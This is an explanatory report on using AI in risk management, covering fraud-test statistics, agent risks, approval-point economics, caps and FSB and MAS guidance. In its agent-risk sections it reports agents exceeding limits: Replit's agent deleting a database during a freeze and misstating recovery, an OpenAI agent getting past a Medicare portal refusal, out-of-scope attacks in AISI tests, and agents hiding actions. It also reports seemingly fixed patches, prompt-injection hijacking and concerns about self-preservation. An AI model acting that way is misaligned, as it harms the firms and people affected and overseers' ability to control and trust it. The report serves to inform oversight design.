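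The remedy is to let a few blocked payments through at random and see what happens. Suppose the bank has blocked 1,000 payments. It picks 50 by lottery, releases them and waits two months for complaints. Thirty prove fraudulent. Since the 50 were a fair sample, about 60% of all the blocks were probably right. The usual approximation for the 95% range is:

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.6 ± 0.14

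An exact calculation, which suits small samples better, gives roughly 45% to 74%. So roughly 450 to 740 of the 1,000 blocks stopped a fraud, and the rest stopped honest customers. The range is wide, but before the test the bank couldn't have ruled out 20% or 95%.

The bank can now also estimate what share of fraud it catches. If customers reported another 150 frauds among the payments it hadn't blocked, there were about 750 attempts and the bank stopped 600 of them, or 80%. Using the ends of the range gives 75% and 83%.

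If the 30 frauds in the test averaged £200, the bank has to refund £6,000. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many releases, which means about 120 frauds and £24,000. In a 2015 talk, Michael Manapat, then at the payments company Stripe, described a way to reduce this cost. The system releases a payment less often the more suspicious it looks, and the analysts correct for this afterwards. If it releases one in ten of the mildly suspicious payments and one in a hundred of the most suspicious, the analysts count each released payment as ten or a hundred, respectively. But a single fraud in the most suspicious group can then change the estimate a lot.

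### When a random test is too costly or wrong

The bank can run this test because it can refund a £200 fraud in full. It shouldn't release a payment that would empty a pensioner's savings, even if it plans to pay her back, because she might spend weeks believing she had lost everything. It can cap the size of payments in the lottery, but the result then applies only to payments below that cap.

The test would be unacceptable for most other risks. Switching off the automatic brakes in every twentieth car to measure their effect could cause those cars to hit pedestrians. A company that left one intrusion in twenty alone could lose its whole network, and the attackers might then use that network to harm other firms.

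Some weaker tests hurt fewer people. Before a company lets software isolate computers, it can run the software for a month without letting it act, while analysts handle the alerts as usual, and then compare its choices with the analysts' findings. The company can also hire testers to stage an attack. When a factory replaces a bearing early, an engineer can cut it open to see how worn it was, or run it on a test bench until it fails. Without reducing any branch's protection, a chain of shops can introduce a new fraud system in half of its branches, chosen at random, and compare losses before extending it to the rest.

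Simulation can help test whether an AI system would prevent harm. In 2021 Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation can reproduce only the circumstances that somebody built into it, so a result like this can support evidence from real crash records but can't replace it.

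### What the successes have in common

The systems with the best records mostly do work whose results somebody can check. Fraud victims complain, injured people make insurance claims and a data centre's customers notice interruptions. Automatic patching does less well because its usual checks are too easy to pass. In the 20 cases where Claude Code only seemed to repair a flaw, its patch stopped the crash and passed the tests. Adding a better check, such as a skilled reviewer, solves much of the problem but makes patching much slower.

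They also work in limited settings. Waymo's cars drive in areas the company has mapped, Narya picks from a short list of responses, and Anthropic's agents had a fixed set of tests and half an hour of training per attempt. A good record in one of these settings is weak evidence of how a system would perform in a wider one. For example, the contest organisers gave the patching systems programs that were ready to build and test, and teams that have since moved on to medical devices have had to make new tools.

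Most of these actions are also easy to reverse. A programmer can restore the previous version of a program, a bank can unfreeze an account, and researchers can delete a badly trained model. This lets a system be wrong fairly often and still do more good than harm.

Driverless cars are the exception, because nobody can undo a collision. They can stop or pull over when something goes wrong, but that can itself cause harm. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Waymo's record shows that a machine can work safely even when its mistakes can't easily be undone, but this took years of trials with safety drivers, and Waymo's cars can still make mistakes around school buses.

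A factory that wants software to contain intrusions could start with the office laptops, where an employee might lose twenty minutes to a false alarm. It should demand far more evidence before letting the same software disconnect a furnace's controller, because the furnace may be ruined before anyone reconnects it.

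## What changes when the system acts

The factory's software poses more risk when it can disconnect the furnace's controller than when it can only send alerts, because it can act on its conclusions. Its accuracy at spotting intruders is the same in both cases.

### A wrong output becomes an event

An agent's mistake can take effect immediately, whereas a mistake by an analytic system has to get past a person before it harms anyone. That person may not check the system's output carefully.

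Anthropic reported four such incidents in 2026, all during security tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test with a live connection, and Claude's actions reached real organisations. If Claude's only job had been to write a plan of attack, the same human error would have led only to a mistaken document.

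### Some actions cannot be undone

A bank can lift a mistaken block on a payment in a minute, but it may never recover money that it mistakenly released to a thief. An agent might make either mistake with a single command, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how much harm its mistakes will do.

Suppose an agent that tidies a firm's records has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting the wrong file each time it deletes one. If the firm has a backup, restoring the file takes half an hour and costs £20, so the average cost is 2p per deletion. If there is no backup and staff need months to recreate the file for £60,000, the average cost is £60 per deletion. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, so the difference comes from whether somebody made a backup before it started.

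Backups don't help once information has leaked. If the agent emails a customer list to the wrong supplier, the firm can ask the supplier to delete it, but can't check that no copy remains. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since an intruder may use the time to destroy the backups.

### Actions can outrun detection

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the exchange let most of the trades stand. The firm lost more than $460 million. The program did not use AI, but it traded much faster than people could work out what was wrong.

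The number of mistakes made before anyone notices depends on how fast the system works, how often it is wrong and how long detection takes. Suppose a clerk makes 10 changes an hour and gets 5% of them wrong, while an agent makes 600 and gets 1% wrong. If a manager checks the work at the end of a 40-hour week, the clerk has made 20 mistakes and the agent has made 240. The agent has a lower error rate, but it works sixty times as fast, so it leaves the manager twelve times as many mistakes to fix. Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use*, a law firm's guide, warns that an agent can repeat an error until the damage is hard to undo.

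Noticing the problem may not be enough to stop it, either. Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents, which researchers linked to OpenAI, used a public German wiki that summer and tried to keep going after its moderators began deleting their pages in June. The moderators had no control over the agents themselves. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI's employees had found out and shut the agents down.

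### Small error rates compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and the task has 50 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

About four in ten tasks will contain at least one mistake. To complete 99% of these tasks without a mistake, the agent could get no more than about one step in 5,000 wrong.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), found that AI agents' results on a set of software and research tasks roughly fitted a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

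In practice, many errors can be corrected. If the agent tests its work and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes about 95% of the 50-step tasks. Errors also often aren't independent. If one task in a hundred has a corrupted file that spoils every step and the other 99 go perfectly, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but 99% of the tasks succeed. A buyer therefore needs to see results for whole tasks, because the same error rate per step can produce very different completion rates.

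An agent that fails at step 30 of a fifty-step task has already carried out 29 steps. An analytic system can make just as many errors in a fifty-step calculation, but a person can throw the calculation away. If an agent cancels all of a factory's old passwords and then fails before issuing new ones, nobody can log in, which is worse than if it had never started. An early error can also misdirect later steps that the agent carries out correctly. For example, it might select the wrong customer and then close that customer's account.

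### The agent's actions alter what it is estimating

Suppose a bank's AI agent correctly estimates that each of 100 small shops has a 5% chance of default, and cuts their overdrafts to be safe. Without overdrafts, many of the shops can't buy stock for Christmas, and the chance of default rises to 20%. About 20 shops default instead of five. The agent's 5% estimate now looks too low in the bank's records. If engineers retrain the agent on those records, it will predict more defaults and may cut overdrafts sooner.

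An agent's action can also make its forecast look worse. If an agent gives a tank a 60% chance of overflowing, then opens a drain and prevents the overflow, the forecast gets a poor Brier score. To judge an agent fairly, its owners need estimates of what will happen if it acts and if it doesn't, but they will see only one of the two outcomes for a given shop or tank.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough to the model's predictions. If they react strongly, retraining may never settle. The same endogenous risk appears in a financial crisis, but here a single bank can create it among its own customers.

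### Tools give attackers something to steer

Attackers may plant text in the emails, invoices or web pages that an agent reads. Wiley Connect describes agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in such material lead the agent to do something its owner didn't intend. An analytic system that reads a planted invoice might write a misleading summary, while an agent with access to the firm's bank account might pay the invoice.

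An attacker who takes control of an agent gains whatever access the agent has. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that US government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. A firm that gives an agent more tools to handle more risks also makes the agent more useful to an attacker.

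### The risk manager becomes a source of risk

An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker's help. In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. The agent also said it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive said that the company kept backups, according to NDTV. The data survived because of these backups, after the instruction not to touch the database had failed.

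In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent got in after the portal refused it some information. OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

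The response was slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August and emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email.

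The Medicare agent only had to find figures, which is a purely analytic task. But it had tools that worked on the open internet, and it used them to get past a refusal. Giving a system an analytic task therefore doesn't prevent it from acting, so its owner also has to control what it can reach.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how often agents exceed their task. In September 2026 it published results from simulated security tests of three OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against software outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally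 after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed systems were in scope.

No real system was involved, and AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the public version would do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in the company's own tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, such as a factory.

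AISI's own work has also caused real incidents. In July 2026, it gave agents live internet access during a routine security evaluation. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and later found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI, whose model was responsible for two of the 19, said the instructions had specified which networks were in scope. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and the disabled safeguards. He has a point, but most firms that use agents lack the specialists in this danger that AISI employs.

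Models from more than one company behave this way. AISI reported in July that every model it tested on security tasks sometimes took out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These tasks involve breaking into systems, so the rates for ordinary office work are probably lower.

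METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a research group that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. The catalogue doesn't show how common such incidents are, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble. But there are enough cases that a firm using an agent to control risks should list the agent itself as a hazard.

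### The case for keeping AI to analysis

One response to all these problems is not to let AI act. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He distinguished a "tool" from an agent. Both work out which action would best serve some goal. A tool then shows a person the answer, with its reasons and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. His example of a tool was Google Maps. A driver can ignore its suggested route if a street is flooded.

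In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worry that very capable agents could learn to deceive people or protect themselves from being switched off, because both would help with almost any goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. The system could also estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

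Mitchell and colleagues take a narrower position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, but they oppose only systems that write and run their own code without human limits. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Staff found the error by checking other warning systems, but an agent with authority to retaliate might have done so before they finished checking.

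In a later paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add that nobody can test an agent fully before release, because its designers can't list every sequence of actions it might take. They also argue that reviewing an agent's outputs doesn't reliably catch its errors. Unreliable review is a good reason to distrust agents, but it is also a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, since a tool is only safe if its user can tell good answers from bad ones.

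### The case for letting it act

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied to the tool proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that people who approve each decision cost money and slow everything down, so a firm that removes them can undercut one that keeps them. He also expected agents to become more capable than tools, because a system that can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and what to calculate next will learn more from the same effort. On this view, even the best system for answering questions would work internally as an agent.

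Later evidence supports the technical half of the argument. Forecasting systems search the web for themselves, and the Medicare agent needed tools just to find some statistics. The evidence for the economic half is mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets, but hardly any of the UK financial firms surveyed in 2026 had given their agents broad autonomy. Losses can also push companies to give agents less autonomy. After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, the company's chief executive promised a mode like Karnofsky's tool, in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

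Another argument is that people are too slow to stop a cyber attack. In December 2026, AISI published results from a test on a well-protected simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended.

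Fifteen hours, or even five, is long enough for an analyst to read an alert and approve a response, provided somebody is on duty at night, so these times don't show that a person has to be left out. The argument for leaving people out is much stronger when an intruder moves from one computer to the next within a minute. The price may matter more than the speed, because at $168 an attempt, a security team might face a hundred attacks at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to detect and respond to intrusions rapidly. The centre didn't say that software has to do this without approval, but few organisations could manage it entirely by hand.

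The last objection is that advice has the same effect as action if nobody checks it. Suppose an analyst receives 500 recommendations a day to block a payment and clicks "accept" on all of them. The bank has an analytic system on paper, but its customers are treated as they would be by an agent, only a little later. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it treated a credit score as an automated decision because the lender relied on it heavily. Confining AI to advice therefore reduces risk only if people sometimes reject the advice for good reasons.

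### Limited delegation

Most practical guidance falls between these positions. The owner lets the agent take some actions alone, requires approval for others and prohibits the rest. Wiley Connect suggests requiring approval for actions that affect consumers, put a lot of money at stake, involve sensitive information or are hard to undo.

The Financial Stability Board's final guidance of October 2026 also calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA, the Singapore broadcaster. The Board dropped a suggestion in its draft that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. That change was sensible, because a new employee whose request was refused by a government website would probably give up or ask a manager, and a firm that expected the same of an agent might leave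 the refusal as its only protection.

Limited delegation works well for irreversible actions because the owner can make the agent wait before each one. It works less well for compounding errors, since a series of small permitted steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. It also depends on the agent staying within its limits, which the Replit agent didn't do. Bengio's guard could help here because it would judge each action independently of the agent that proposed it.

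### Economic claims, safety claims and the evidence for each

Branwen's claim about competition is economic. If he is right, confining AI to analysis will be hard to sustain without laws or agreements, but agents may still be unsafe. Karnofsky, Bengio and Mitchell make claims about safety, which could be correct even if every firm ignored them. The argument from cyber attacks combines both kinds of claim, that slow defence is expensive and that it is dangerous.

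The two kinds of claim can easily be true at once, because the firm that saves the money may not be the one that suffers the harm. The imaginary bank needed 22 analysts to check its fraud alerts. If each costs £40,000 a year, an agent that replaces them saves £880,000. But the agent also locks up to a thousand honest customers out of their accounts every day. If that causes each of them £10 worth of trouble, they lose up to £3.65 million a year. The bank then gains at its customers' expense, unless enough of them leave or it has to compensate them.

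A bank could test the claims separately with an experiment. For three months, it would send each payment that its model flags to one of three places at random: an analyst, an agent that acts alone, or an agent that needs approval above £500. The model would stay the same, so differences in the results would come from who was allowed to act. The bank would assess safety by counting frauds that got through, honest customers blocked and hours they spent locked out, and economics by adding up staff costs, refunds and lost customers. If the analysts rejected almost none of the alerts, that would support the objection that the model's advice was already action.

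Testing Bengio's proposal requires building a Scientist AI and seeing whether it answers hard questions as well as an agent with the same computing power. If it does much worse, that would support Branwen's technical argument. It would also help if AISI repeated its test of out-of-scope actions on each new model, to show whether the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra continues.

No short experiment can settle the disagreement about rare disasters. Even if an agent completes 10,000 tasks without serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the same calculation as for the chemical plant. At that rate, a firm running a million such tasks a year could expect 300 serious incidents.

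## Setting what an agent may do without approval

A firm that lets an agent act within limits has to set those limits before the agent starts work. In its draft guidance of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A limit that takes effect only after someone notices a problem may therefore come too late.

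Suppose a bank wants an agent to pay invoices for its business customers. The bank should list the agent's possible actions, grade them, and grant only the access the agent needs. It should also decide where the agent must wait for approval, limit how much the agent can do in total, and widen the agent's authority only when evidence supports doing so.

### Listing and grading the actions

The list should cover everything the agent could do with its tools and passwords, including things nobody wants it to do. If its login for the payment records also lets it delete them, the list should include deletion. The agent that got into the Medicare portal only had to find some figures, so a list based on its task would have left out getting into the portal.

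The list also goes out of date. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the Board said in its final guidance of 15 October 2026 that an agent's actions and capabilities can change, especially when it gets new tools or prompts. Somebody has to revise the list whenever an engineer adds a tool or rewrites a prompt.

The bank then grades each action by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the bank could reverse it, and how uncertain the error rate is. Its grading might look like this:

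| Action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Evidence on error rate | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Small | Yes | Plenty | Acts alone |
| Pay a long-standing supplier | Up to the invoice's value | Usually | Plenty | Acts alone, up to a cap |
| Pay a new supplier | Up to the invoice's value | Rarely, if the supplier is a thief | Little | One person approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | All later payments to that supplier | Rarely | Little | Two people approve |
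| Delete payment records | Loss of the evidence needed to trace mistakes | Only from a backup | None | Prohibited |

The bank should grade an action by everything that could follow from it. For example, changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but if the new details belong to a thief, the agent will correctly follow its instructions and send the thief every later invoice payment.

Some actions are harmless separately but dangerous together. An agent that can both read customer files and send emails can leak the files.

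If the bank has little evidence about an action, it should assume that the error rate might be high. Even if the agent has paid 200 new suppliers without a mistake, its true error rate could be about 1.5%, by the same calculation as for the chemical plant. The bank therefore has a reason to require approval despite the perfect record.

### Granting no more access than the agent needs

Prohibiting an action in an agent's instructions isn't enough to prevent it, as Jason Lemkin found when Replit's agent deleted his database during a code freeze. Giving the agent a login that doesn't have permission to delete anything is much safer.

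The Financial Stability Board's draft calls this principle "least privilege" and applies it to agents and any sub-agents they use. It also suggests keeping agents away from payment systems, so that the agent prepares a payment and a person sends it. The bank in the example wants the agent to send payments itself, so the bank has to rely more on its other limits.

An agent's attempt to reach an unauthorised system or delete files does no damage if its login lacks the permission. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports one of the Board's case studies, in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

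The draft also suggests giving each agent its own identifier. Staff can then see which agent made a payment and withdraw its access without stopping the others. Software can also grant temporary access, for example to one customer's invoices while the agent is paying them.

An agent with tightly limited access may stop halfway through a job because it lacks a permission. A busy engineer may then solve the problem by giving it access to everything.

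### When an approval point pays for itself

An approval point is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that reviewers catch, and L the loss that the firm can't recover if a wrong action goes ahead. A review saves L only if the action is wrong and the reviewer catches it, so the average saving is p × d × L. The review costs c in the reviewer's time and w in delay. It pays when:

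p × d × L > c + w

L depends on how much harm an action does and how much of that harm can be undone. If the bank sends £9,000 to the wrong account and gets £4,000 back, L is £5,000. If it gets everything back, L is only the cost of recovering the money.

Suppose the bank's agent makes 10,000 payments a day, 0.2% of them are wrong, each wrong payment loses £5,000, and each review costs £5 including the delay. Without review, the bank makes 20 wrong payments and loses £100,000 a day. Reviewing every payment costs £50,000 a day, so the bank breaks even if its reviewers catch half of the wrong payments. If they catch 60%, they save £60,000 and the bank gains a net £10,000 a day.

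The bank can gain more by reviewing less. Suppose a risk score picks out the riskiest tenth of payments, and these account for 70% of the expected loss. With reviewers who catch 60% of errors, the daily figures are:

| Payments reviewed | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | £50,000 | £60,000 | £10,000 |
| The riskiest 1,000 | £5,000 | £42,000 | £37,000 |
| The other 9,000 | £45,000 | £18,000 | −£27,000 |

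Payments in the riskiest tenth have an average expected loss of £70 each, so reviewing them saves money even if reviewers catch only one error in 13. The other payments have an average expected loss of £3.33 each, less than the cost of a review, so reviewing them would lose money even if reviewers caught every error.

The Board's draft mentions dual authorisation, in which two people must approve any payment above a certain value. If the second reviewer catches 60% of the errors the first one missed, or another 24% of all errors, the second review saves £16.80 per payment in the riskiest tenth but only 80p per payment in the rest. It costs an extra £5 per payment. The second review is worth much less if the reviewer can see that a colleague she trusts has already approved the payment.

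Waiting for approval can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose one in ten of the disconnections that the factory's security software proposes is wrong, and a reviewer would catch 80% of those mistakes but take ten minutes. Wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs £20, so review saves £1.60 on average. If an intruder does £1,000 of damage during the ten minutes in each of the other nine cases, the average cost of waiting, w, is £900, and the software should disconnect the laptop immediately. Wrongly disconnecting the furnace's controller costs £200,000, so review saves £16,000 on average, and the software should wait for approval unless the delay would cost more than that.

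The rule compares averages, so it can miss a loss that the firm couldn't survive. A £20 million payment with a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong has an expected loss of £2, so the rule would allow it without approval. A small bank that would fail if it lost £20 million should require approval anyway, because such a loss is outside its risk appetite.

### Correct payments that reviewers refuse

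Reviewers also refuse some correct payments, leaving suppliers waiting for their money and customers facing late fees. If reviewers refuse a share f of the correct payments, and each refusal costs r, the rule becomes:

p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × r

Suppose the bank's reviewers refuse 5% of correct payments and each of these refusals costs £20. This adds about £1 to the cost of each review. Reviewing every payment would then gain only about £20 a day instead of £10,000, while reviewing the riskiest tenth would still gain about £36,000.

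The bank can make this problem worse by rewarding reviewers only for the errors they catch, because they then face no penalty for refusing a doubtful payment. The Board's draft suggests rewarding the quality of reviewers' decisions. That measure should count wrong refusals as well as missed errors.

### If the error rate is misjudged

These results depend on p, which the bank has to estimate. Reviewing everything loses £20,000 a day if 0.1% of payments are wrong and gains £70,000 if 0.4% are. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth gains £16,000 in the first case and £79,000 in the second, as long as that tenth still accounts for 70% of the expected loss.

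Misjudging which payments are risky does more damage. If the risk score is useless, the tenth of payments it ranks riskiest accounts for only 10% of the expected loss, the same as a random tenth. The bank's gain falls from £37,000 to £1,000, and payments with a total expected loss of £90,000 go out without review. If that tenth accounts for less than about 8% of the expected loss, reviewing it loses money. This could happen if thieves learn how the score works and design their invoices to look safe.

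The error rate can also rise among payments that nobody reviews. In the original example, six of those 9,000 payments are wrong each day. If a new scam raises the number to 60, the bank loses £300,000 a day. Unpaid suppliers will complain eventually, but perhaps not for weeks.

The bank should therefore also review a random sample of the low-risk payments. Checking 100 a day costs £500. Before the scam, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would find a wrong payment in the sample about once every 25 days. After it starts, they would find one every two or three days, which should prompt an investigation.

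The bank shouldn't rely on the agent's own estimate of p. A forged invoice that leads the agent to pay may also lead it to rate the payment as safe. A separate score based on other information, such as the age of the receiving account, is more likely to catch the forgery.

### Capping the total as well as the single action

If payments under £500 don't need approval, the agent could pay out £199,600 from one customer's account in 400 payments of £499. A fault could cause this, or an attacker who knows the limit. The bank therefore also needs to cap the total the agent can pay without approval.

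The right daily cap depends on how long a fault could continue before anyone noticed. If the bank is willing to risk at most £90,000 of one customer's money and might take three days to spot a problem, the agent should pay out no more than £30,000 a day from that account without approval. If the bank could spot problems within a day, it could raise the cap to £90,000.

A cap per customer wouldn't stop a thief who takes £400 from each of 1,000 customers. The bank could also cap how much the agent sends to any one recipient, and set an overall cap slightly above a normal day's total. An overall cap might have stopped Knight Capital's faulty software much sooner than its staff did.

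Agents that share a task should also share a cap. If ten agents can each pay out £30,000 from the same account, the real limit is £300,000. For actions that don't involve money, a firm can cap the number of actions instead, for example how many accounts the agents can freeze or files they can change in an hour.

Caps will sometimes stop legitimate work. A customer may have far more invoices to pay at the end of the month, so somebody has to be available to check them and raise the cap.

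### Widening authority on evidence

The Board's draft suggests limiting an agent's access to data, systems and other agents until the firm is confident that the agent can use them safely. The firm can use the approval rule to decide how much evidence is enough for that confidence.

The bank can find p × d without knowing either number separately, because it is the share of reviewed payments that reviewers correctly stop. With L at £5,000 and reviews at £5 each, review no longer pays if reviewers stop fewer than one wrong payment in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the bank needs about 3,000 reviewed payments in a row without finding an error:

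0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This result could mean that the agent makes very few mistakes or that the reviewers approve everything without looking. The draft suggests investigating when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. The bank could have an experienced investigator recheck some of the approved payments and compare the approvals with later complaints. If the reviewers are approving payments without looking, the bank should improve the reviews before deciding whether to drop them.

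An agent's record on one kind of action is weak evidence of how well it will do another. An agent that has paid 3,000 long-standing suppliers correctly may still be bad at spotting a fake new one. A new model, tool or prompt also makes the earlier record less relevant, so the bank should bring back some reviews after each major change.

The bank should also decide in advance when to reduce the agent's authority. For example, three wrong payments in a week could automatically restore the approval point. If managers choose the trigger only after something goes wrong, they may be reluctant to give up the savings.

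### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers many of these steps but leaves the numbers to each firm. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested defining which actions an agent must never take and which need approval, including high-risk actions and any outside its original scope.

The draft had already linked oversight to risk and autonomy. The final version's risk-based triggers apply that principle through specific conditions for each use, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report. CNA reports that the Board now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses.

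Risk-based conditions are better than a simple value threshold. If none of the money is recoverable, a £20,000 payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong has an expected loss of £2, while a £4,000 payment to a new supplier with a one-in-50 chance of being wrong has an expected loss of £80. A rule that required approval only above £10,000 would send the first payment to a reviewer and let the second through.

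The Board's decision to stop describing agents as "synthetic employees" also affects how firms should expand an agent's authority. A bank may reasonably give an employee more authority after a year of good work because her abilities won't suddenly change, but an agent's abilities can change as soon as somebody gives it a new tool.

Unlike the Board's voluntary practices, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

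The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all types of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, firms should meet the first group of expectations from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.

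Under the guidelines, firms should consider the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy a system has. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough for low-impact uses such as proofreading emails, while credit and insurance decisions need stricter controls. Firms should also keep an inventory of their AI systems that records approved uses and who is accountable. Firms remain accountable even if another company built the system.

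The other document, a white paper from July 2026, deals specifically with agents. In it, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms proposed a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that record each proposed action and verify that it is within the agent's mandate and risk limits before the agent can carry it out. The framework also covers when to involve a person, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that the framework isn't regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect.

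SAFR's automatic checks fit the approval rule well because they can be very cheap. A check that costs the bank a penny and catches only 5% of wrong payments still saves an average of 50p per payment. The bank should run such a check on every payment and use human reviewers for cases that software can't judge. But a check can enforce only limits that somebody has written. It would approve a payment to a thief if the amount and the recipient met all the conditions. Firms have tested SAFR in areas such as payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, but Xinhua gives no figures for how many errors it caught.

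US banks have long relied on guidance about model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the best-known version in 2011. They defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and asked banks to have independent, knowledgeable people challenge it. This approach works well for a fraud score but is less suited to an agent, which can delete the wrong file without making any numerical estimate.

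The Federal Reserve and other US bodies published a newer document in 2026, which a US bank should check before relying on the 2011 guidance. The Financial Stability Board's draft cites the 2026 document on assessing models' performance, but cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for good practice on agents. A bank shouldn't assume that validating a model is enough to decide what an agent may do without approval.

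### Whether regulators should set the limits

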